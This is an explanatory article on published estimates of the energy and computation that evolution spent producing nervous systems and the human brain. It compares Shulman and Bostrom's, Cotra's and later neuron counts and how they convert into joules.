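# Estimates of the energy evolution spent producing the human brain

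## What the estimates measure and where they came from

The human brain is a product of roughly 600 million years of evolution among animals with nervous systems. Estimates of the energy that evolution spent producing it are attempts to add up the energy all those animals used to run their neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system, over the whole period. "Spent" is a loose word, since the animals burned food to stay alive and natural selection did not aim to produce humans.

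The literature is small, and most of it comes from people who study artificial intelligence (AI) and wanted a high-end guess at the computation needed to build a machine with human-level abilities. They reasoned that if evolution found the human brain by trial and error, a computer that could repeat all of that trial and error ought to find something comparable. They were estimating computation, so they counted computer operations and seldom mentioned energy.

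### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Like energy, computation has one unit for an amount and another for a rate. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing, uses FLOP for the size of a whole computation and FLOP/s for the speed of the hardware. Older papers often write FLOPS for the rate, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.

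The quantities differ so widely that authors compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave round figures of a hundred billion neurons (10¹¹) for animals of near-human intelligence, a million (10⁶) for a bee, and a thousand (10³) for slugs and worms. By these figures, a person and a worm differ by eight orders of magnitude. An error of a factor of two in any one input hardly matters on that scale.

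Metabolic energy is the energy an organism releases from food to keep its tissues working. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers signalling between neurons. A neuron sends electrical signals to its synapses, the junctions where it releases molecules that influence whether the next neuron fires. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, the brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and closer to 50% in infants. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 97 watts. A fifth of that is a little over 19 watts, close to the usual round figure of 20 watts for a human brain.

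The brain's power consumption hardly changes with what it is doing. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed imaging studies of glucose use and blood flow, and concluded that effortful tasks raise consumption by only about 5% over rest. At least half of the brain's energy goes to holding steady voltages across the membranes of neurons, so that they are ready to fire. Estimates of energy use over evolutionary time can therefore assume the same brain power whether an animal is hunting, resting or escaping. The evidence comes from humans, though, and applying it to fish or insects is an assumption.

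### The basic formula

Natural selection works as a search. Offspring differ from their parents, some of the differences are heritable, and animals whose bodies and behaviour suit their surroundings leave more offspring. Each new genome is in effect a candidate design, and the life of the animal that carries it is the test. No test in nature uses less energy, because the brain has to grow, learn and run on food until the animal breeds or dies.

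In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that a computer program that imitates evolution needs both a supply of variants and a fitness function, a procedure that scores them. Scoring typically takes more computation than producing the variants. To score variants for intelligence, a program would plausibly have to simulate a brain's development, learning and thinking. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than animals, because an elephant would take far more computation to score than a roundworm, though each is one trial.

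For energy, the same reasoning gives a formula with three factors:

*energy spent = number of animals alive × power per nervous system × duration*

The estimate is in joules if power is in watts and duration is in seconds. The full formula sums over kinds of animal, *E* = Σᵢ ∫ *N*ᵢ(*t*) *P*ᵢ(*t*) d*t*, where *N*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of animals of kind *i* alive at time *t* and *P*ᵢ(*t*) is the average power of one of their nervous systems. The short version replaces these with averages over all animals and all times.

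The first factor is the number of individuals alive at any one moment, not the number that ever lived, so lifespan does not enter the calculation. A population of a million insects that each live a month uses as much energy in a year as a population of a million similar insects that each live a year, although the short-lived population includes twelve times as many individuals over that year.

For one human brain from birth to the age of 20, the number alive is 1, the power is about 20 watts and the duration is about 630 million seconds. The product is roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours. (A child's brain does not draw exactly 20 watts throughout, but the error is small by the standards of the subject.)

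The formula reflects choices about what to count. It covers only nervous tissue, meaning neurons and their supporting cells, whether or not they form a brain. Since the adult brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, counting the whole body would multiply the figure for an adult human by five. The formula also includes animals that were never ancestors of humans. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), who reviewed one such estimate, describe it as covering all animals from the earliest ones with neurons to modern humans. Counting only direct ancestors would give a far smaller figure, but it would omit the unsuccessful candidates, which also use energy in any search.

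The count excludes bacteria and other single-celled life. This choice matters a great deal because, by the figures Shulman and Bostrom cite, such cells outnumber insects by more than eleven orders of magnitude. They exclude them because an engineer can skip much of what early life had to evolve. For example, computers run on electrical power, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. They note that the physicist Eric Baum disagreed, holding that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, in the organisation of the genome. If he is right, a count that begins with the first neuron leaves out some of the relevant evolution.

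### Energy spent, operations performed and the energy of a rerun

Discussions of what evolution "used" often conflate three quantities. The energy spent is the metabolic energy that past nervous systems took from food. The operations performed are the arithmetic steps that an author judges equivalent to what the neurons did. The energy of a rerun is the electricity that computers would need to simulate it all.

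A single brain shows how much the energy used in biology can differ from the energy a computer would need to perform the same number of operations. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long 2020 report on AI forecasting, assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in a passage quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022). At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP over 20 years, using about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. A computer that performs 10¹² operations per joule would need about 175,000 kilowatt-hours to do the same. Doubling the computer's efficiency would halve the energy it needs but would not change the energy the brain used.

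The number of operations performed is the least certain of the three, because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic and each estimate depends on what is counted as an operation. Even the firing rate can be counted in different ways. Quanta Magazine gives a neuron's theoretical maximum as 500 signals a second and its actual average as about 4, and a signal that reaches a synapse triggers a release of molecules only about 20% of the time. An estimate based on the maximum rate will be about 100 times higher than one based on the average, for the same brain using the same amount of energy.

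Most published totals count computational operations rather than joules. Cotra's calculation has the same form as the energy formula but uses FLOP/s per animal instead of watts. A figure in joules therefore usually has to be derived by dividing the total by a number of operations per joule. Using the value for nervous tissue gives the energy originally spent, while using the value for computer chips gives the energy needed to rerun the computation on them.

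### Origins of the argument

The argument behind the estimates predates them. In his 1976 essay, Moravec observed that the number of possibilities to examine when searching for the best arrangement of components grows exponentially with the number of components, but that building in stages, from small assemblies to larger ones, makes the task manageable. He thought these constraints applied to evolution as much as to technology, so anything found in nature could not be impossibly hard to design or build. His analogy was flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

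Moravec thought that AI needed more computing speed, just as aircraft had needed enough engine power for their weight. He reckoned that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-pixel image every second. The standard research computer of the day took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image, making it at least 1.6 million times slower. He believed that the gap could close in ten years and that machines might match people within the next decade, which proved far too early. He compared computers with a single living brain and left out the resources evolution used to produce it. This weakens his argument, because a laboratory might still be unable to reach a design that took evolution a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years.

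*What Is Thought?* (Baum, 2004) came closer to the missing quantity with a very rough estimate, quoted by Palermo (2020) in *Book Review*, that evolution ran through 10³⁵ creatures on the way to human beings. Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰, five orders of magnitude either side of that figure. Baum wanted to know whether evolution could have succeeded by brute force. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit, so 10³⁵ trials would be only enough to test every program of about 116 bits. He put the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, far too long to find by brute force. But a cleverer search that needed only *n*⁴ trials to find the best program of *n* bits would require about 10³² trials for a program of that length, and evolution may have had that many.

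Baum's figure counts the individuals that ever lived, so it measures the number of trials, not the resources they used. Palermo adds that simulating the outcome of a single creature's life would take many more orders of magnitude of computation. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the AI researcher Shane Legg judged in 2008 that evolution's full computational resources were far out of reach. But he expected people to repeat its progress faster and with less computation, partly because nervous systems appeared so late in the history of life.

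The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its compact form in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He also lists possible objections, including that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. His version gives no quantities except a loose "before long", by which he means within centuries.

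Shulman and Bostrom devoted most of their paper to the objection from luck. Their concern was an observation selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to ask how hard it was, so its evolution here is weaker evidence than it looks. They also separated two arguments that earlier writers had mixed. One is that since blind evolution solved the problem, the problem cannot be extremely hard. This argument needs no figure for evolution's effort. The other is that engineers could run an artificial evolution on fast computers, which works only if the computers are fast enough. To test the second argument, they made the first numerical estimate of the computation that past nervous systems performed. They concluded that the necessary computing power was not well within range unless engineers could search far more efficiently than evolution did. Some proponents had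 thought it was, according to an overview on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety.

Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the estimate as one of several inputs to forecast when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI). The report defines TAI as AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI's summary explains, Cotra used six hypotheses about how much computation the training would take. One, the evolution anchor, assumes about as much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Another, the lifetime anchor, assumes only as much as one human brain performs while growing to adulthood, which she sets at 32 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, describes the anchors as "intuitively compelling guesses"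 that she combined into a weighted average.

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. A language model's first and usually largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. This is the stage people most often compare to evolution, though they don't always make the comparison in operations. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had answered concerns about AI's power needs by pointing to the 20 years of food, and the long evolution, behind every educated person.

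## Counting the operations of past nervous systems

The formula for energy also gives the number of operations when watts are replaced with FLOP/s. Published estimates span about ten orders of magnitude, and nearly all of that variation comes from different assumptions about the FLOP/s of each neuron or animal.

### Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count

Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which make up much of the mass of land animals. They took a world population of 10¹⁹ insects from a 1952 estimate. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately erred on the high side by assuming that every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gave 10²⁴ neurons. They then multiplied by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (tiny crustaceans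 that drift in the sea) and other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time. Humans before agriculture had less than one in ten million of these neurons, since there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how closely the simulation follows the biology. Shulman and Bostrom put the simplest models at about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model, which divides the neuron into many segments and calculates the voltage in each, takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much as Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that represents whole groups of neurons could take a hundred to a thousand times less computation per neuron than the simplest single-neuron model.

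Shulman and Bostrom then imagined a computer that would simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Nervous systems are younger than that, so this too is an overestimate. The computer would have to simulate a billion seconds of neural activity every second, for all 10²⁵ neurons. They gave the required speed as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying this speed by the 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the total number of operations. The total does not depend on the choice of one year, since a computer that took ten years could run at a tenth of the speed.

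The following table works through their inputs at each level of detail.

| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

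The top of the published range matches this arithmetic, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. Shulman and Bostrom printed 10³¹ FLOP/s, while the least demanding neuron model gives 10³⁴. To reach 10³¹, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation about every 17 minutes, and every model they list needs more than that. The total should therefore run from about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, rather than starting at 3 × 10³⁸ as the printed lower end implies.

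The correction helps their argument. They compared the requirement with Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and remarked that even a century of continued progress would not close the gap. At the pace they cited, 6.7 years per order of magnitude, a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude. The K computer's successors would then fall just short of 10³¹, the printed lower end, so the remark is barely true for that figure. At 10³⁴, they would still be too slow by a factor of a thousand.

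An estimate of computation per neuron may also be too low for brains with dense connections. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, a human brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom took their per-neuron figures from a 2008 study of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, that study estimated that simulating a whole human brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even as a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² with detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ with the chemistry of its metabolism. The gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ probably exists because each neuron in a network has thousands of synapses, which a simulation also has to update. Shulman and Bostrom noted in passing that humans have many synapses per neuron, but they counted only neurons.

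### Cotra's derivation of 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked with whole animals instead. She needed the time since the first neurons and the amount of computation going on at a typical moment. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the point where animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. (A few lines later she writes of about a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. On this scale the difference is small.)

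For populations she relied on Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, a web page whose author describes the figures as "my own amateur estimates". It puts the world's nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, at 10²⁰ to 10²². Cotra took the middle value, 10²¹. She assumed that each nematode performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, citing the roughly 7,500 synapses of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long that biologists have studied in great detail. The rest is multiplication:

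*10²¹ nematodes × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP*

Cotra based her choice of a worm on a comparison between the smallest and largest brains. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is not far below the nematodes' 10²⁵. But the human population has been large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. Before agriculture, there were fewer than 10⁷ people, who together would have performed under 10²² FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the worms' total. Cotra concluded that the average ancestor was tiny and performed very few FLOP/s. "Ancestor" here loosely means a typical animal, since most of the animals in her count have no living descendants and modern nematodes are cousins of humans.

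Cotra wrote that she had not investigated her estimate's inputs very thoroughly, that more research could easily improve them, and that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others. Her sum leaves out animals other than nematodes with equally small nervous systems, as well as whatever cells did before true neurons evolved. She added that simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

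Each of these omissions makes the total too low. But she also thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations or a less noisy test of fitness. She made no adjustment in either direction and called this "an easy fudge". So 10⁴¹ is partly an estimate of what past nervous systems did and partly a compromise about what a developer would need.

### Insects, nematodes and fish

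Shulman and Bostrom built their count up from insects and did not mention nematodes, while Cotra counted only nematodes. Much of the disagreement comes from different interpretations of which animals the 10¹⁹ "insects" are.

The most detailed count of neurons is Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?*, last updated in 2018. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also advised Cotra on her report, commissioned it. It traces the figure of 10¹⁹ to surveys of soil, where most of the animals were mites and springtails (small wingless animals no longer classed as insects). In two of the surveys, other animals made up less than 5% of the total. Nobody had formally counted a springtail's neurons, but scaling down from a fruit fly by body size gives about 5,800. If 1% to 5% of the animals have brains like a fruit fly's and the rest have brains like a springtail's, land arthropods (insects,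 mites, spiders and their relatives) have between 6 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom's figure, for the same number of animals, is 5 to 17 times higher.

Nematodes have very few neurons each but are extraordinarily numerous. An adult *C. elegans* has 302, and BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* gives fewer than 300 for the central nervous systems of the smallest worms. In one study that Eukaryote Writes Blog used, samples from 12 sites around the world averaged 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. Combining this density with surveys of the ocean floor gives about 4 × 10²⁰ worms and 1.2 × 10²³ neurons. Older reports of several million nematodes per square metre lead to higher figures.

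Grilo (2025) made a newer count in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* to compare the welfare of different species. He took the populations of soil animals from recent scientific surveys, which confirm the figure of 10¹⁹ soil arthropods and the finding that about 95% are mites and springtails. His numbers of neurons per animal have a weaker basis, because he used guesses from a chatbot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the typical springtail, mite and nematode.

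| Neurons alive at one time | Shulman and Bostrom | Eukaryote Writes Blog | Grilo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land arthropods | 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² |
| Nematodes | no figure | 1.2 × 10²³ to 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ (soil only) |
| Fish | no separate figure | 4 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| Humans | under 10¹⁸ (before agriculture) | 6 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Nematodes account for the most operations in both of the later counts, though not by much. Insects account for the most only if one assumes that every mite and springtail has a brain equivalent to a fruit fly's.

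Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary puts the total at 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ neurons. The full text gives 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ because its upper figure for nematodes is 2.7 × 10²⁴ neurons. That would require about 9 × 10²¹ worms, twelve times the largest population in the text, so the summary is probably more reliable. Grilo's groups add up to about 2 × 10²³ neurons, excluding nematodes on the ocean floor. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ therefore looks 10 to 50 times too high. The estimates agree well by the standards of the subject, which suggests that the number of neurons is one of the more certain inputs.

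Cotra's 10²¹ worms have about 3 × 10²³ neurons in total, in line with the later counts. Her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹, but this is a coincidence, because the differences in their assumptions largely cancel out. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 30 times as many neurons running for three times as long, but at the lower end of their range they assign 1 FLOP/s to each neuron, while Cotra's figure for a nematode works out at 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

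The same division for a human brain gives about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Cotra's figures for the two species are fairly consistent per synapse, at roughly one to ten operations per second, but human neurons have far more synapses than worm neurons. This is a problem for her choice of a worm, because she compared only the two extremes, and fish fall between them. The world's fish have somewhat fewer neurons in total than its nematodes, but fish are vertebrates, and their neurons may have many more synapses than a worm's. If a fish neuron performed as many operations as a human one, the world's fish would perform between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, or 10 to 200 times as much as all the nematodes. The total over 10¹⁶ seconds would rise to between 10⁴² and 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP. A fish neuron probably performs fewer operations than a human one, but it would have to perform far fewer for the nematodes'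 total to be larger.

### A model based on biomass

The Median Group, a small research organisation, used a model that does not require a census. It multiplies the total mass of living animals by typical ratios of brain to body mass to estimate how much brain tissue they have, then converts that into FLOP/s using estimates for the human brain.

Humans are a simple example. Do the Math, a blog on energy and the environment, puts the mass of all living people at 394 million tonnes and the mass of their brains at about 11 million tonnes, at 1.4 kilograms each. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a kilogram of brain performs about 7 × 10¹⁴, and all human brains together perform about 8 × 10²⁴. This matches Cotra's figure, as expected, because both use the same assumption about the brain.

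The method becomes less reliable for other animals. By these figures, the brain makes up about 1/36 of a person's body, but *Small animals have enormous brains for their size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a ratio of around 1/6 for insects, higher than for any known vertebrate. Applying the human ratio to insects would underestimate their brain tissue by a factor of six. There is also no strong reason to think that a kilogram of ant brain does the same amount of computing as a kilogram of human brain. Ants and small fish have far more neurons per kilogram of body than people do, so models based on mass will rank the animals differently from models based on neurons.

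One of the people who built the Median Group's model later explained that they had spent a couple of hours on it, mostly to check the rough order of magnitude, and no longer remembered where every input had come from. For changes in biomass over time, this person pointed to a question on Quora, a public question-and-answer website. They recommended spending more time on the inputs and expected that doing so would change the numbers. The group concluded that no foreseeable computer could simulate evolution. An error of several orders of magnitude might not change that conclusion, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the total itself.

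### What a FLOP means for a worm

Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so an estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s for a worm means that a computer of that speed could replace the worm's nervous system. The estimate depends on what the computer has to reproduce.

One answer is that the machine has to do whatever the brain does for the animal, by any method. Joe Carlsmith took this approach in a report for the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance at its tasks. For one type of brain model, his best-guess median was around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the value Cotra used for humans, but he cautioned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on this. The other answer is that the machine has to reproduce the biology itself, at some chosen level of detail. Shulman and Bostrom took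 this approach when they estimated the computation needed per neuron.

For a worm with 302 neurons, the least demanding model takes about 300 FLOP/s and the most detailed about 4 × 10¹². Cotra's estimate of 10,000 FLOP/s is near the bottom of this range. With 10²¹ worms over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total could be anywhere from 3 × 10³⁹ to 4 × 10⁴⁹ FLOP, depending only on the model. Better surveys of soil or the sea floor would therefore barely narrow the range. Converting the total into joules carries over the full error.

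With a faithful simulation of a worm, researchers could measure the FLOP/s it requires by simplifying the simulation step by step until its behaviour no longer matched the animal's. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) acknowledges the sceptics' complaint that there is "still no convincing digital worm", decades after biologists mapped the connections between its neurons. Researchers have reconstructed insect brains, collected much richer data and built several prototype models, but nobody has yet tested whether 10,000 FLOP/s is enough for a nematode.

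### Operations inside cells

All of an animal's cells process information, not just its neurons. Every cell copies its DNA when it divides, and reads parts of it to make proteins. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, included this activity in his discussion of how much computation evolution required. He wanted to know why programmers had never evolved a useful program from scratch, defining a useful program as one that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He considered several explanations, including poor simulated environments and software being unsuited to evolution, and looked most closely at a shortage of computing power.

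Yampolskiy quoted Shulman and Bostrom's calculation for nervous systems in full, including the lower end of 10³¹ FLOP/s that does not follow from their inputs, so his paper is not an independent check on their count. His figures for DNA come from other authors. One group estimated that all the cells on Earth contain 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. If cells read all of it at 30 letters a second, they would perform about 10³⁹ operations a second. They read only part of it at any time, but nobody knows how much. Active *E. coli* bacteria read about a quarter of their genes.

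Yampolskiy also quoted a calculation by Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, of how many operations life has spent copying DNA. Mahoney assumed 10³¹ cells, mostly bacteria, each with a million base pairs and dividing about every million seconds. Over three billion years this comes to 10⁴⁸ copying operations, or about 10⁵⁰ operations if reading DNA and making proteins are included. The other group's rate, kept up for the same three billion years, would give about 10⁵⁶, a million times Mahoney's higher figure. Another passage that Yampolskiy quoted puts the number of generations since life began at only 10¹², and notes that a mobile phone performs many more steps than that in an hour.

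These numbers differ so much because they measure different things, and none of them is in FLOP. Copying one letter of DNA is not a multiplication. An engineer who wanted to evolve an artificial brain would not need to imitate the chemistry either, since a computer can copy a file directly. The molecular totals are therefore a poor guide to how much computation rerunning evolution would take, unless, as Cotra suspects, the development of a very simple animal cannot be simulated without much of its molecular detail. They matter even less for estimating the energy that nervous systems used, because the energy a neuron gets from food already includes what it uses to read its genes and build its proteins, whether or not that counts as computation.

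## Turning operations into joules

To turn Cotra's count of 10⁴¹ FLOP into energy, one needs the number of operations that nervous tissue performs per joule. The usual starting point is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and which Cotra assumed to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The conversion takes two steps:

*10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule*

*10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule = 2 × 10²⁷ joules*

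Over 600 million years, this is an average of about 10¹¹ watts, or roughly two-thirds of what the brains of the people alive today use. (Over the 10¹⁶ seconds to which Cotra rounded the duration, the average is 2 × 10¹¹ watts.)

The brain's power consumption is the most certain input. Most of the estimates collected in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) were between 10 and 20 watts. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) gives a higher estimate of 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Using 10 watts instead of 20 would put the total at 1 × 10²⁷ joules, and using 25 would put it at 2.5 × 10²⁷ joules.

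### Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain

The brain's speed in FLOP/s is far less certain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it.

The mechanistic method counts events in the brain and assigns each a number of operations. Signals reach the brain's synapses around 10¹⁴ times a second. At about one FLOP per signal, the estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using about 100 FLOP per signal, to cover learning and the processing inside a neuron's branches, raises the estimate to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

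The functional method takes the computation a computer needs to do the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, which sends its output to the brain through about a million cells. He assumed that each cell detects an edge or a movement ten times a second and that each detection takes 100 calculations, which gives 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons or synapses, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Newer models that predict the retina's actual signals take far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

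The limit method is an argument from the brain's power and the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, that the requirement is very unlikely to exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The communication method compares signal traffic in brains and computers. Carlsmith had not checked its results closely and gave them little weight.

He relied most on the mechanistic method and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10²¹. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a much higher estimate for the brain, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

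The table shows what happens to the energy if the total stays at 10⁴¹ FLOP and only the figure for the human brain changes.

| Assumed speed of a human brain (FLOP/s) | Operations per joule | Energy for 10⁴¹ FLOP (joules) | Average over 600 million years (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10⁹ |
| 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 10⁵ |

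The bottom row cannot be right, because 10⁵ watts would power only 5,000 human brains. The error comes from raising the figure for humans without raising Cotra's figure for worms. Most reasons for thinking that a human brain performs more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, such as elaborate processing inside each neuron, also apply to worms. If both figures rise by a factor of 100, the total becomes 10⁴³ FLOP and the brain performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, so the energy is still 2 × 10²⁷ joules.

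The FLOP/s estimates for worms and humans affect the result only through their ratio. Cotra gave a worm 10⁴ FLOP/s and a human 10¹⁵, so the conversion assigns a worm's nervous system 10⁻¹¹ of a human brain's 20 watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. Multiplying this by 10²¹ worms and 10¹⁶ seconds again gives 2 × 10²⁷ joules. The FLOP/s estimates therefore amount to an assumption about how much power a worm's nervous system uses.

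Carlsmith's figures are also for the computing that would be *enough* to do the brain's work, which can be far less than the brain does. In his example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many neural signals, but a computer does it in one FLOP. A person who took a minute to do it would use about 1,200 joules of brain energy for that one operation. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) suggest that the brain's efficiency may remain unknown until researchers define a "BioFlop", a biological equivalent of the FLOP. They add that its value may be hard to determine because neurons do not compute digitally.

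### Worms, insects and mammals

Whether a worm gets as many operations from a joule as a human does depends on what determines a nervous system's energy use.

One candidate is the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel compared three rodents and three primates, including humans. From mouse to human the number of neurons rose about 1,200-fold, but the energy used per neuron, including its supporting cells, varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the six species. A human brain with 86 billion neurons uses about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron. If worm neurons used as much, the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* would need 7 × 10⁻⁸ watts, 350 times the power assumed in the conversion. The worm would then perform only 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, and the total would be 7 × 10²⁹ joules.

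That is probably too high. The constancy holds for averages over whole mammalian brains, but energy use per neuron varies widely within a brain. Herculano-Houzel found that a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are. Carlsmith notes that the most common neurons in the cerebellum have comparatively few synapses. Energy use may therefore follow the number of synapses more closely than the number of neurons. A worm neuron has only about 25 synapses, compared with thousands for a human neuron.

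A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each of the worm's 7,500 synapses uses as much energy as a human one, its nervous system needs between 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ watts. The conversion's 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts is near the bottom of this range, so the total could be as high as 1.5 × 10²⁸ joules. But according to *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, the energy used per synapse may be five or six times lower in monkeys and humans than in rats and cats. If operations are proportional to synapses, a rat gets only a fifth or a sixth as many operations per joule as a person, and a worm may do no better than a rat.

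Insects fall in between. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that a honeybee worker has about 810,000 neurons in a brain of about one cubic millimetre, which weighs roughly a milligram. Based on the figures in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, human brain tissue uses about 15 watts per kilogram. At the same rate, the bee's brain would use 15 millionths of a watt, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ watts per neuron, a twelfth of the human figure. To match the human brain's 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, each bee neuron would have to perform about 900 FLOP/s. This is close to the 1,000 FLOP/s Shulman and Bostrom gave for the simplest models of a neuron, so the human conversion factor is at least plausible for a bee. If worm neurons used as much power as bee neurons, Cotra's worms would have used about 6 × 10²⁸ joules.

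The assumption that bee and human tissue use equal power is crude. *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis of slow and fast cognitive phenotypes in honeybees* reports that even within one species, bees with larger brains used less energy per unit of brain mass. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* measured brain energy use directly, by placing intact ant brains in small wells of nutrient solution and recording how quickly the oxygen ran down. This method gives a brain's power but not the number of operations it performs, so better measurements would improve a direct estimate of energy more than they would improve the conversion from FLOP.

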